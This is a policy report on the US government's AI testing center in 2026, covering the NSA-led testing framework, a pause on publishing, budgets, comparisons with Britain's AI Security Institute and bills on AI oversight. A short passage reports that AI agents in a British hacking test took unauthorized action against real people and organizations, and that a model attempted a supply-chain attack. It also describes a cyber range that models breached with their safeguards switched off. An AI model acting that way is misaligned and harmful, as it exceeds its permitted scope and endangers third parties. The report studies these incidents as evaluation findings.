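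Under the framework, a developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days. In the order, this period comes before the developer gives the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, though news reports often describe it as 30 days before release. If a developer planned to give a model to selected banks and power companies on September 1 and to the public on October 1, the government could get it on August 2 at the earliest. If the government kept its access after September 1, it would have the model for about 60 days before the public did.

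Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer that offered three days would still comply with the order. An earlier draft reportedly had a 90-day window. Automated hacking benchmarks can be finished in 30 days, but an experiment measuring how much a model helps human volunteers might take longer.

The framework is voluntary, and the order states that section 3 does not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. That limit applies only to section 3, and section 5 preserves the powers that departments already have by law, so the order does not rule out the government blocking a release. Ten days later, Lutnick used existing export powers to restrict Anthropic's models.

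The order doesn't mention the center or cancel any of its duties or agreements. But Biden's memorandum required the NSA to share its classified results with the center, and Trump's order does not. A developer with a model that is good at hacking can still go to the center, but the government's formal judgment about that model now depends on a threshold set by the NSA.

Commerce's role also shrank under a related memorandum that Trump signed on June 5. According to a Congressional Research Service summary, it directed the secretaries of defense and energy, the director of national intelligence and the director of the NSA to work with companies on the security of data centers and advanced AI. The summary does not list Commerce. A year earlier, the AI Action Plan had given NIST and the center part of the work on standards for secure data centers.

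There are good reasons to involve the NSA this deeply. Its staff know how real attackers work, and most of the center's staff cannot use such knowledge in an unclassified test. A secret threshold is also harder to evade. Nvidia designed its H20 chip to fall just below a published export limit, and a developer that knew the NSA's exact test could similarly train a model to score just below the threshold.

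A developer cannot plan for a threshold it does not know, and outsiders cannot check whether the NSA treats competing companies alike. The NSA also has its own uses for a model that is good at hacking. The center has more of the right experts than NIST had in the Dual_EC affair, but it has no formal role in setting the threshold.

The order covers only hacking. A model that was bad at hacking but could help someone make a dangerous biological virus would not count as a covered frontier model, and the center would still have to rely on its own voluntary agreements to test it. The Congressional Research Service points out that developers may decline to take part, the order provides no new money, and federal systems holding confidential details about frontier models would be an attractive target for spies.

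### The instruction to stop publishing

A week after Trump signed the order, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that administration officials had told the center to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out the order. The Journal's report, which Gizmodo summarized in *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, relied on unnamed sources and identified Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of the officials who gave the instruction. The center would still evaluate models and work with other agencies. Some officials believed the order gave a new group work that the center already did. Asked about this, a White House spokeswoman said many agencies were contributing to Trump's AI agenda.

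The *Journal* connected the instruction to growing concern that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. A public report could conceivably help a criminal choose a model, but the center's reports are mostly scores and comparisons, and the center could have left out or delayed anything that would help an attacker.

On June 26, Senator Ted Budd wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, asking that the center's research be published as far as possible. He evidently thought that they could lift the pause. In the letter, which the Office of Senator Ted Budd's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026) reproduces in full, he praised the NSA's expertise, wanted it to work with the center, and did not object to its new role.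 He also wrote that the order lets the NSA's director decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers, but the order tells the agencies to share them "as appropriate" and does not clearly give that choice to one official.

The center still published some work during the pause. In July it published its assessment of GLM-5.2 and, with the British institute, its assessment of Kimi K3. NIST's December list of the center's work also has an entry on GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released on August 14. This is apparently another evaluation, which would be the sixth of Chinese models since 2025. The list also includes the practices for handling incidents during training and testing, and the draft guide to measuring uplift. The statement that the center "has stopped publishing its research", in an Associated Press report carried by ABC News in November, was therefore too broad.

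The center has published no evaluation of an American model since 2024. That gap began before June, so the instruction cannot have created it, though it may have prolonged it. Officials may have meant the pause to cover only American models, or they may have exempted Chinese models because the Action Plan included a request for reports on them.

Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, made a narrower complaint to Lutnick in August, that the center had stopped publishing results from testing Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points. The Action Plan had told the center to run these tests and publish the results "as appropriate". The results were missing, as he said, but the center's report on DeepSeek V4 already lacked censorship scores in May, before the reported instruction, so the pause is probably not the whole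 explanation.

### Fall's resignation

Fall resigned on July 20, after three months. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Arvind Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University who had become NIST director three weeks earlier, would also serve as acting director of the center. The Commerce Department expected to name a permanent director within weeks but has not done so as of December.

A Commerce official told Axios that the department had always meant Fall's appointment to be temporary and that Raman had been reviewing candidates for several weeks. This may be true, but NIST had called Fall the center's director in May without mentioning that he was temporary, and if the department had planned his departure from the start, it could have had a successor closer to ready. Khanna's letter cited public reporting that the White House had forced out both Burns and Fall. There is good evidence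 of this for Burns, but Axios reported only that Fall resigned, not why.

The vacancy came at a bad time, as the White House was finishing the testing framework and debating whether to restrict Chinese models. As director of NIST, Raman probably has more standing in Washington than the head of one small center. But he also has the rest of NIST to run, and the center has nobody whose only job is to argue for it when other agencies want its work.

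### A finished framework that outsiders cannot read

The White House announced on August 3 that agencies had completed the voluntary framework on time. It would not disclose the contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using the framework, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On August 4, White House staff went over the framework with companies, including Nvidia.

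Sources told Axios that the White House did not intend to publish the framework (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). Forlini (2026) reported that only a select group of companies would know the details. The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework, which many people had expected to read. A White House official told Axios that the administration would not necessarily "broadcast" a document to everyone just because it was unclassified.

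If the benchmark were published, developers could train on it, or a hostile government could learn what the NSA knows about attacks. These reasons for secrecy do not apply to the framework, which is mainly a set of procedures that would not help anyone write an attack. It should cover how the government protects a company's model, who may see the model and which trusted partners get it early.

The order also calls for rules on how the government may use the models it receives. These rules could settle whether the NSA may use an unreleased model for its own intelligence work or only test it. Companies may know the answer, but the public and most foreign governments do not. When Axios asked the European Union and Britain whether they might be among the trusted partners, the EU declined to comment and Britain did not respond.

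Secrecy also gives the companies that were consulted an advantage over those that weren't. A smaller developer that wasn't consulted may not know whether its next model is likely to be covered, or what it would have to hand over. The White House said it was talking to "many more" companies than the three that commented on the draft, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

NIST, by contrast, normally publishes drafts and takes comments from anyone, partly because of what it learned from Dual_EC. It still did so in 2026 for its guidance on evaluation. That summer it also started AITE, a separate testing program. Defense One (2026) reported that outside organizations would supply unpublished data sets, each with a meaningful task, and that developers would submit models for NIST to test on them, with the first evaluations due in August. This resembles NIST's face recognition tests,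 which keep the test data private but explain the method. The White House could likewise have published its framework's procedures and kept the hacking tasks secret.

Transformer wrote in July that the center would reportedly play a "crucial" role in the framework, and Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) confirmed in October that it had a role, but neither could describe it in detail.

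### A new name and an intelligence chief in charge

By early fall, Trump had ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026). The center therefore changed its name for the second time, to CAISSI. It probably did so at the end of September, since Khanna was still using the old name in August and the current version of NIST's retitled AI topic page, *Super intelligence* (2017), is dated September 30. NIST kept the center's list of duties almost unchanged, so the new name matters much less than the changes in who supervised the work.

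On October 4 Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, critical infrastructure organizations and civil society groups. He chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members. Reuters described Clayton as the administration's AI czar, responsible for coordinating federal efforts to keep the American lead in AI.

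After October, the head of the NSA set the threshold for covered models, and the director of national intelligence, who oversees the NSA and the other intelligence agencies, coordinated AI policy as a whole. Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, noted that CISA was missing from the new project. CISA is a civilian agency that works with hospitals, banks and utilities on security, and the June order had made it one of the three leaders of the testing process. Its absence suggests that Commerce was not the only civilian department losing influence.

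Lutnick himself had influence. In June, Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) had put him first on its list of the people running AI policy, as two of the administration's main AI advisers were stepping back or leaving. His power came from his access to Trump and from export controls, and it did little to protect the center's work from other agencies.

### Who the center's staff answer to

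On October 12 Reuters, citing the news site The Information, reported that the administration planned to move three unnamed senior officials from the center to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department and wanted the center's leaders closer to White House decisions on AI.

A senior Commerce official gave a different account, saying that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to manage the center with him six months earlier, which would have been around April. If so, White House officials may already have been helping to run the center when they removed Burns, and Lutnick had already asked Cairncross to share control when Cairncross gave the instruction in June to stop publishing. But the official had a reason to give this account, because it makes a loss of control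 look like Lutnick's idea.

In November the Associated Press reported that the White House had recently asked the center's officials to report informally to one of its offices. Its sources were two former government officials who wanted to protect colleagues still working there. The two reports agree that control shifted toward the White House but differ on how far. Moving three people's jobs there would be a visible reorganization, while an informal request might not move anyone. In December the center is still formally part of NIST, and NIST's pages do not mention the White House as the center's supervisor.

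### Weight and money, or political influence

The main argument for moving the center closer to the White House is that officials had been ignoring it. Transformer called the center "sidelined" and said it was only peripherally involved in the June decision about Anthropic's models, though its staff seem to have tested one of them days earlier. Good measurements are of little use if decision-makers do not have or trust them. Staff who report directly to Cairncross can at least tell him, before he acts, if a reported flaw is less serious than it sounds.

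Britain offers some support for this view, because its testers seem to have combined closeness to power with independent findings. The British institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and its interim director used to be the chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA. Transformer judges the institute more influential across its government than the American center, although it has no regulatory powers either. The institute still publishes, and the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic released with their 2026 models credit it with finding several vulnerabilities. They credit the American center with none, though it may have found some that the companies did not mention.

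But the British institute also has a much larger budget and staff, and it has been influential without giving up public reports. In the United States, by contrast, the White House dismissed a director largely because of where he used to work, and Cairncross reportedly helped stop the center from publishing. Critics can worry about what the same people would do with more control without assuming bad motives.

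The record supports a concern that officials will keep unwelcome results from the public, though there is no public evidence that anyone has changed a result. Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether officials had withheld results for American models. Even if no one orders a false score, a testing center can lose its independence if staff learn which findings cause trouble and write more cautiously about them. The AP quoted Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, who hoped for nonpartisan or bipartisan experts in such posts. An expert with a fixed term and a right to publish would be better protected than one who answers informally to a president's aides.

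Supporters of the move told the AP only that it might help with funding. OpenAI had also asked policymakers to give the center more money and support, but in November the center's allocation was still $10 million a year. White House officials can ask Congress for more or find it elsewhere in the budget, but an informal reporting line doesn't oblige them to.

An informal line also makes it unclear who is responsible for the center's decisions. When Budd wanted the center to publish again, he wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios. Khanna sent his questions about the same decision to Lutnick. Both choices were plausible, and until someone formally settles who is in charge, the White House and the Commerce Department can each refer Congress to the other.

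## Budget, staff and computing at the end of 2026

Congress provided "up to $10,000,000" for the center in fiscal year 2026, out of at least $55 million for NIST's AI work, according to Federal Budget IQ. ABC News still reported the center's allocation as $10 million in November. That is a small budget for testing frontier models and far less than it costs to build them.

### What $10 million pays for

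Other estimates of the center's budget are slightly higher. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, puts it at about $15 million a year, counting half of a $10 million loan the center received from a federal technology fund for 2025 and 2026. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* lists a base of $11 million and requests $27 million for 2027.

NIST lists 93 positions for all its AI work in 2026 but does not give the center's share. The think tank assumes that a technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including benefits and overhead. At that price, the center's whole allocation would pay for

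$10,000,000 / $350,000 ≈ 29 people,

with nothing left for computing or outside contracts.

NIST's requested increase would add 34 positions, including five scientists to evaluate models and two specialists in offensive hacking. The highest salary among them would be $169,279. In its estimate, the think tank assumes salaries of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal scale in Washington, and warns that senior researchers will cost more. So even if Congress provides the full $27 million, the center may struggle to fill its most senior posts.

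NIST also told Congress that it would publish four reports on frontier models in 2027 with its existing money, or eight with the increase, rising to 12 a year by 2029. It made that promise before White House officials reportedly told the center to stop publishing.

Computing costs less than staff. The Institute for Progress estimates that the center would need $26 million a year for a basic version of its assigned work and $84 million for all of it. It sets computing at 8 percent of staff and overhead costs and contracts at another 10 percent, so the larger budget would include about

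$84 million × 0.08 / 1.18 ≈ $5.7 million

for computing. The smaller one would include about $1.8 million.

These amounts may be too low. In 2026 the British AI Security Institute found that agents score higher when testers let them use more computing power, and that the limit on computing power also affects how fast AI appears to be improving (*Updates on AISI's work*). The center sets a limit of 1 million weighted tokens per task on its main hacking benchmark. A tester that can afford only a low limit could miss an ability that a well-funded attacker would find. Anthropic promised in June to provide computing power for government tests, which helps but makes the center more dependent on a company it is testing.

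The center's agreements provide for classified testing, which needs secure rooms and computers. NIST's building budget doesn't appear to include money for them. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) breaks down the $87.8 million NIST requested for its buildings in 2027. Annual operating costs would take $53.8 million. Most of the rest would go to building controls ($8.6 million), heating and cooling ($7.7 million), elevators and emergency repairs ($5.5 million each), and roofs and waterproofing ($4 million). The center's staff can presumably use secure rooms at the NSA or a national laboratory, but the NSA or the laboratory would then decide when the rooms are available.

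NIST as a whole has much more money than the center. Its 2026 budget was $1.85 billion, but about $663 million of that was for projects chosen by members of Congress, which left roughly $1.18 billion for the agency's own programs. By May 2025 NIST had, by its own count, lost about 420 employees through departures and dismissals, or about one in eight.

The administration requested only $854 million for NIST for 2027. It proposed cutting quantum research and biotechnology by about a third each and ending a $175 million program that helps small manufacturers. AI was the only program it wanted to expand. The center is therefore a favored part of an agency that the White House wants to shrink, and scientists elsewhere in NIST may see it as a competitor for funding.

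The center's budget is small partly by choice. The Institute for Progress estimates that about 70 percent of NIST's main research account is flexible, so the agency's leaders could move more of it to the center without a new law. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a House hearing in January that the center "can certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026). Rep. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who is sponsoring a bill on the center, thought it probably needed close to $100 million a year.

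### What Britain gets for eight times as much

The British government planned to give its AI Security Institute £66 million in the year to March 2026 and £60 million a year after that until 2030, according to DSIT (2025), the department that runs it. At about $1.33 to the pound, £60 million is $80 million, eight times the center's allocation. The Institute for Progress calculates that the center would have $850 million a year if the American government spent the same share of its much larger budget on testing AI as Britain does.

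A report from December 1, 2026 gives a good example of what the British money buys. The institute had built Zero Energy, a cyber range that simulates a company network for practicing attacks. Testers had deliberately left a way into their earlier ranges, but this time they tried to build a secure network and see whether a model could find a way in that they had missed. The work took five months, with help from the security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

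The institute ran three OpenAI models on the range, one of them before its release.

| Model | Successful attacks | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | n/a | n/a |

Twelve successes in a row do not prove that GPT-6.2 Astra would always succeed, but they rule out a low success rate. A model that succeeded 78 percent of the time would have only about a 5 percent chance of 12 straight successes:

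0.78¹² ≈ 0.05.

The true rate on this range is therefore probably above 78 percent. The models also experimented and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen on its earlier ranges. The institute concluded that the results support OpenAI's decision to put both Astra models in its "Critical" category for hacking ability.

The test was easier than attacking a real company in some respects. Nobody was defending the network, and a setup mistake gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains. The AI Security Institute also switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, so its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns that the results do not show what the public versions will do.

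Running the models was cheap. At the median cost, the 12 attacks by GPT-6.2 Astra come to about $2,000. Building the range was the expensive part. If ten people worked on it for the full five months at $350,000 a year each, their time alone cost

10 × $350,000 × 5/12 ≈ $1.5 million.

The size of that team is a guess, but if it is right, one such test would use about 15 percent of the center's annual allocation.

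Such a range would also need replacing quickly. Two models have already beaten Zero Energy on every attempt, so it can no longer show which of them is better at hacking. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer". The Institute for Progress estimate assumes that many tests will last for years before they need major changes, so $84 million a year may pay for less hacking testing than the estimate assumes.

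The center can save money by sharing British tests. In July the two institutes tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 on a simulated network that was apparently The Last Ones, an earlier British range. Sharing works well while the two governments want to test the same things, but it gives the center less say over which tests exist.

Britain's AI Security Institute publishes far more than the center. It put out about 40 posts between February and October 2026, on subjects including fraud, biology, and whether models would sabotage safety research. It announced the Zero Energy results about two weeks after OpenAI released the newer model. The institute, a civilian tester, had examined an unreleased American model, taken advice from a security agency, and told the public about a dangerous ability without publishing instructions for an attack.

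The institute's funding explains how it could build the test, but not why it could publish the result. The center was also small in 2024, when it published results on two American models, so its silence about American models since then is more a political decision than a financial one. Britain may also find it easier to publish because most of the companies it tests are American, so a bad result does little harm to British industry.

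The institute's large budget has also not made its testing safe. During a routine hacking test in 2026, its AI agents took unauthorized action against real people and organizations. A later investigation examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that others rely on). The institute published both findings and tightened its security, though more work remains. A center that wants to run similar tests will need money for containment as well as for the tests.

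### The price of a frontier model

President Biden's 2023 order used 10²⁶ operations as its threshold for a very large training run, and the leading developers have very probably passed it since. It still gives a useful minimum. Nvidia's H100 chip can do about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Suppose it averages 40 percent of that speed during training. The run would take

10²⁶ / (0.4 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 2.5 × 10¹¹ seconds

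of chip time, or about 70 million hours. If each chip rents for $2 an hour, the bill is about $140 million. This fits the Federation of American Scientists estimate of tens or hundreds of millions of dollars.

To finish in 90 days, or 2,160 hours, the developer would need

70,000,000 / 2,160 ≈ 32,400 chips.

An H100 can draw 700 watts, and the rest of the server, the network and the cooling might double that. The cluster would then need about 45 megawatts, roughly what 38,000 American homes use on average. Newer chips do the same work with less electricity, but developers have mostly used such gains to train bigger models.

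| NIST funding in 2026 | Amount | Share of a $140 million run |
|---|---|---|
| The center | $10 million | 7 percent |
| All AI work | $56 million | 40 percent |
| All laboratory programs | $844 million | 6 times the cost |

NIST could therefore pay for one such run if it gave up a sixth of its laboratory work. But the final run is only part of the cost of developing a large model. A developer also pays for failed experiments, training data and researchers whose salaries are several times the federal limit, and it soon has to start on the next model.

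The cost of large clusters is a better guide to what a lasting program would need. The disputed deal to lease Oracle's chips to Tencent, which reportedly involved shipping 100,000 Nvidia chips, was worth $7 billion. That is nearly four times NIST's 2026 budget and 700 times the center's. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, 100,000 chips would need about 140 megawatts, and the latest chips draw more than an H100. Congress could provide money on this scale, as it has for other technologies, but neither NIST nor the center could find it within its present budget.

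### Satellites, supercomputers and a reactor

Besides trade officials and statisticians, the Commerce Department includes the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which forecasts the weather. People who doubt that Commerce could run such a program often overlook NOAA. It operates satellites about 22,000 miles above the equator that watch storms around the clock, and others that pass over the poles. It also depends on two supercomputers, in Virginia and Arizona, so that forecasts can continue if one fails.

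NOAA shows that Commerce can keep complicated technology that lives depend on working every day for decades. An AI program would need the same discipline to protect its models and keep its data center running. But NOAA is mostly an expert customer and operator. NASA manages the development and launch of the main weather satellites, and a contractor, General Dynamics Information Technology, supplies and runs the supercomputers.

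Its computers are also much too small for frontier AI. After an upgrade in 2023, each could do 14.5 quadrillion operations per second at its peak. Together they would reach 10²⁶ operations in

10²⁶ / (2 × 1.45 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 3.4 × 10⁹ seconds, or about 109 years.

The comparison is a little unfair, because weather models use 64-bit numbers and AI training can use shorter ones. Even if shorter numbers made the machines four times faster, they would still need 27 years.

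NOAA has also had a bad experience with shared control. In the 1990s the White House told it to build polar satellites with the Defense Department and NASA. The three agencies wanted different things, and by 2010 the program was years late and its estimated cost had roughly doubled. The White House then split it up. This matters for AI because the June 2026 order also divides a technical project among several departments.

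NIST has run a nuclear reactor in Maryland since the 1960s to produce neutrons for research. The center that runs it has 194 positions and a budget of $53 million, five times what the AI testers get. In February 2021, a fuel element that operators had not properly secured overheated and was damaged. The reactor stayed shut for about two years, until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission let it restart. NIST can therefore operate dangerous equipment, but it has made a serious mistake doing so. An independent regulator kept the reactor closed after that mistake, and a frontier AI program at Commerce would have no equivalent regulator today.

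### Billions for chip makers

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 gave Commerce about $50 billion to support the American chip industry. The department put the program's offices inside NIST, hired people who understood chips and finance, and awarded more than $30 billion in about two and a half years. The program is still making awards. NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces Letters of Intent With 4 Companies* (2026) describes an October plan to provide up to $389 million for research on semiconductors for energy, as much as 39 times the center's annual allocation.

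The CHIPS program is the best evidence that Commerce could direct a frontier program through contracts with private companies. Its staff had to judge technical plans, negotiate with some of the world's largest manufacturers, and tie payments to progress. The program also shows that NIST can grow quickly when Congress gives it money and a clear task.

The CHIPS program is weak evidence that Commerce could *build* frontier AI. Intel and TSMC design and run their own factories, and they would have wanted new ones even without the grants. The government mainly influenced where they built and how soon. A frontier program might have to make a developer act against its wishes, such as by delaying a profitable model for more safety research, and a subsidy would need much stricter terms to do that. The department's later decision to turn Intel's unpaid grants into shares shows how quickly a secretary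 can change the purpose of such a program.

### A National AI Laboratory

The Federation of American Scientists wants Commerce to add technical capacity through a federally funded research and development center. The government pays for such a center and sets its goals, but a university or other private organization runs it and hires the staff. The California Institute of Technology runs NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory this way. Commerce already sponsors a small center of this kind for cybersecurity, run by the nonprofit MITRE.

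The National AI Laboratory would study how frontier models work and how to measure them, develop methods for international standards, look for security flaws, and advise on export promotion and controls. It would also respond quickly to urgent problems. A group like this could have told Commerce within days whether the reported flaw in Anthropic's Fable 5 gave attackers anything new.

The Federation says a prototype laboratory with dozens of researchers and support staff might cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. It compares the full laboratory, for which it gives no price, to the Software Engineering Institute, a similar center that works for the Defense Department. The Institute has about 700 staff and a budget of $130 million a year, or about $186,000 per person. If AI specialists cost the $350,000 each that the Institute for Progress assumes, $130 million would pay for only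 about 370 of them and leave nothing for computing. A laboratory that could compete with AI companies for staff would probably be smaller or more expensive than the comparison suggests.

The Federation wants the laboratory to study models that companies have already trained, and perhaps to train small ones for experiments. Neither version would train frontier models, and even the full laboratory's annual budget would not cover the $140 million training run.

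The laboratory's main advantage is in hiring. It would not have to follow federal pay and hiring rules, and it could offer researchers more freedom to publish than many companies do. The Federation argues that some researchers would accept lower pay for that freedom, since many in industry have looked for university jobs despite the much lower salaries. The argument is plausible, but it depends on whether Commerce would let the laboratory publish bad news about American models, a right the contract would have to guarantee.

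The center would oversee the laboratory, and the two would exchange staff and information. This oversight is the weakest part of the plan. Federal rules let an agency sponsor such a laboratory only if the government has enough in-house expertise to judge the work. The Federation says the center would provide that expertise, but a center with $10 million a year would be supervising a laboratory 13 times its size. The laboratory would also pay better and recruit from the same small group of experts, including the center's own staff. NIST could come to depend on its contractor as much as it depended on the NSA over Dual_EC.

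The Federation partly anticipates this problem, since it also wants to strengthen the center and create a foundation to raise private money for NIST. But if Congress paid for only the laboratory or a bigger center, the center would be the safer choice, because it would be useful even if the laboratory never opened, whereas the laboratory would be risky with a weak center. Expanding the center would also be faster than setting up a laboratory, which has recently taken about 18 months from the first announcement. AI testing can change in less time than that, as the British institute's hardest hacking test was beaten in the first round of testing that used it.

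## Bills and proposals on where oversight should sit, 2024 to 2026

No law creates the center, so a secretary of commerce can rename or redirect it without a vote in Congress, even if its funding grows. Since 2024, members of both parties have proposed ways to change this. Some proposals would give the center a legal charter. Others would let the government stop a dangerous model, though they differ on which agency should have that power. None of the bills has become law.

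### Two Senate bills to test models before release

In April 2024 Mitt Romney, then a Republican senator from Utah, and three other senators published a framework for dealing with extreme AI risks. They left open whether oversight should sit in the Commerce Department, the Department of Energy, a new agency, or a body that would coordinate existing agencies.

By December 2024, the senators had settled on Commerce. Their Preserving American Dominance in AI Act would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the department, led by its own under secretary. The office would have reviewed a frontier model's safeguards against biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber attacks before the developer could release it. The senators introduced the bill on December 19, and it expired when that Congress ended two weeks later.

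Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chose the Department of Energy instead. Under their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of September 2025, anyone developing a model with more than 10²⁶ training operations would have to join a federal testing program. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and model weights on request, and could not release a model without complying. Violations would carry fines of at least $1 million a day. The bill would not preempt state laws. The department would also draw up options for Congress, including nationalization, in case superintelligence seemed likely, so the bill goes further than most toward a government frontier program.

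The Energy Department has advantages as a home for oversight because its national laboratories have supercomputers and cleared staff, and already test models for nuclear risks. But the department also runs the Genesis Mission, which promotes AI in science, so moving oversight there would replace one conflict between promotion and safety with another. The worry about foreign trust also applies, since the department builds nuclear weapons.

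### A charter inside NIST

Rep. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, has worked mainly to keep the center in NIST. In January 2026 he announced plans to make its work permanent. MeriTalk traced the plans to the recommendations of a bipartisan task force he had co-led in the previous Congress. His *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would establish the center in NIST by law and rename it again, to the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

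The June 16 version would keep most of the center's current work, including classified and unclassified tests under voluntary agreements. It would give the director no regulatory power and would not override state laws. It would authorize $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 through 2032, though the charter would expire five years after enactment.

Some of its smaller provisions would strengthen the center's position. White House officials would have to include the center's director in any interagency process on AI policy, and the director could send assessments straight to the National Security Council. The center would also publish a definition of "covered frontier system" within 180 days. Since June the director of the NSA has set a secret threshold for covered frontier models, so the government could end up with two definitions, and developers could read only the center's.

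The bill's only provision on the center's location is an optional study. The secretary may examine whether to move the center to another Commerce agency or make it an agency of its own, and may recommend new powers and funding. The study need not consider any home outside the department.

As a separate agency, the center would no longer compete with quantum physics and building repairs for NIST's money, and its head would probably have more standing in Washington. But it would lose some of its everyday contact with NIST's scientists and would no longer have a NIST director between it and the secretary.

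The House Science Committee approved the bill 29–0 on June 25. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), Obernolte called the $20 million "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million. He withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right figure. He also withdrew an amendment to lift the bill's limit of 15 specially paid experts, who could earn up to the vice president's salary. The chairman, Brian Babin, supported more money but did not want the amount to endanger the bill.

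The House Science Committee added work on autonomous AI, which Lutnick's 2025 list of duties had left out. It adopted amendments on standards for AI agents, research into how models reach their answers, and tracking AI systems that do AI research by themselves.

### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

Obernolte had already published a much more ambitious plan on June 4 with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Their 269-page discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), would have the secretary of commerce establish the center but does not require it to be in NIST. The center would get $100 million a year for three years and could collect fees from large developers and their auditors.

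Under the draft, the center would mostly oversee other testers. It would license private "independent verification organizations", and any frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to hire one. The process would work roughly like this:

1. The developer publishes a plan for managing catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.
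2. The auditor examines the company's unredacted records, staff and systems, and reports to the center on whether the plan is adequate and whether the company follows it.
3. If the auditor later learns something that makes its earlier approval invalid, it has seven days to tell the center. The developer then has seven days to say what it will do.
4. The center can demand extra audits or refer a violation to the attorney general, who can seek fines of up to $1 million a day and a court order.

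The director could not personally order a company to delay a model. The draft also doesn't require a developer to follow an auditor's advice, though the director could write rules on when a correction would be mandatory.

For three years, states could not enforce laws aimed specifically at the development of AI models, though they could still regulate how people use the finished products. The timing favors developers because the limit on states would take effect immediately, while the audits and risk plans would not be due for a year. All of these provisions would expire together, so the main federal duties would apply for two of the three years in which states could not enforce those laws.

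The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) called the draft the best chance yet for significant federal action but reported that groups representing industry, civil society and labor opposed it. One safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reported that the White House was skeptical of any strict requirements on companies.

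On July 23 Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower and tougher bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), under which a new under secretary of commerce for AI security would license auditors. Their *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) does not mention the testing center, so in about seven weeks they had moved the main regulatory job from the center to a political appointee.

The bill sorts developers into tiers by revenue and spending over three years. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to publish a report on it and disclose serious incidents. A company with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending would also need a risk plan and a yearly audit. A company with over $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would need a licensed assessor with continuing access to its records.

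A company would have to pass both tests to enter a higher tier. A startup that had raised and spent $3 billion but sold nothing would stay in the lowest tier, however dangerous its model. The under secretary could raise the thresholds but not lower them, so if better methods let developers build dangerous models with less computing power, those developers could remain in a lower tier.

The act's main novelty is an emergency power. If an assessor concluded on a Monday that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have until Thursday to tell the secretary of commerce. The secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days on preliminary evidence, and for another 90 days after a written finding. That is

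45 + 90 = 135 days

before the secretary would need a fresh finding. The developer could demand a hearing at which the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

The emergency power is large, but it has more safeguards than the one Lutnick used on Anthropic in June 2026. Each order would have to include its basis and the conditions for ending it, whereas Lutnick did not say in his letter what the models had done. The emergency power would also be the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. But a later secretary might still use export law by citing, as Lutnick did, the risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence.

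| | AI Security and Innovation Act | Great American AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home | Center in NIST | Center under the secretary of commerce | New under secretary of commerce |
| Power to stop a model | None | Only through a court | Secretary's emergency orders |
| Money | $20 million a year | $100 million a year, plus fees | No sum in the sponsors' summary |
| State law | No override | Three-year override of laws on model development | Override of new state duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports |
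| Expiry | After five years | After three years | None in the sponsors' summary |
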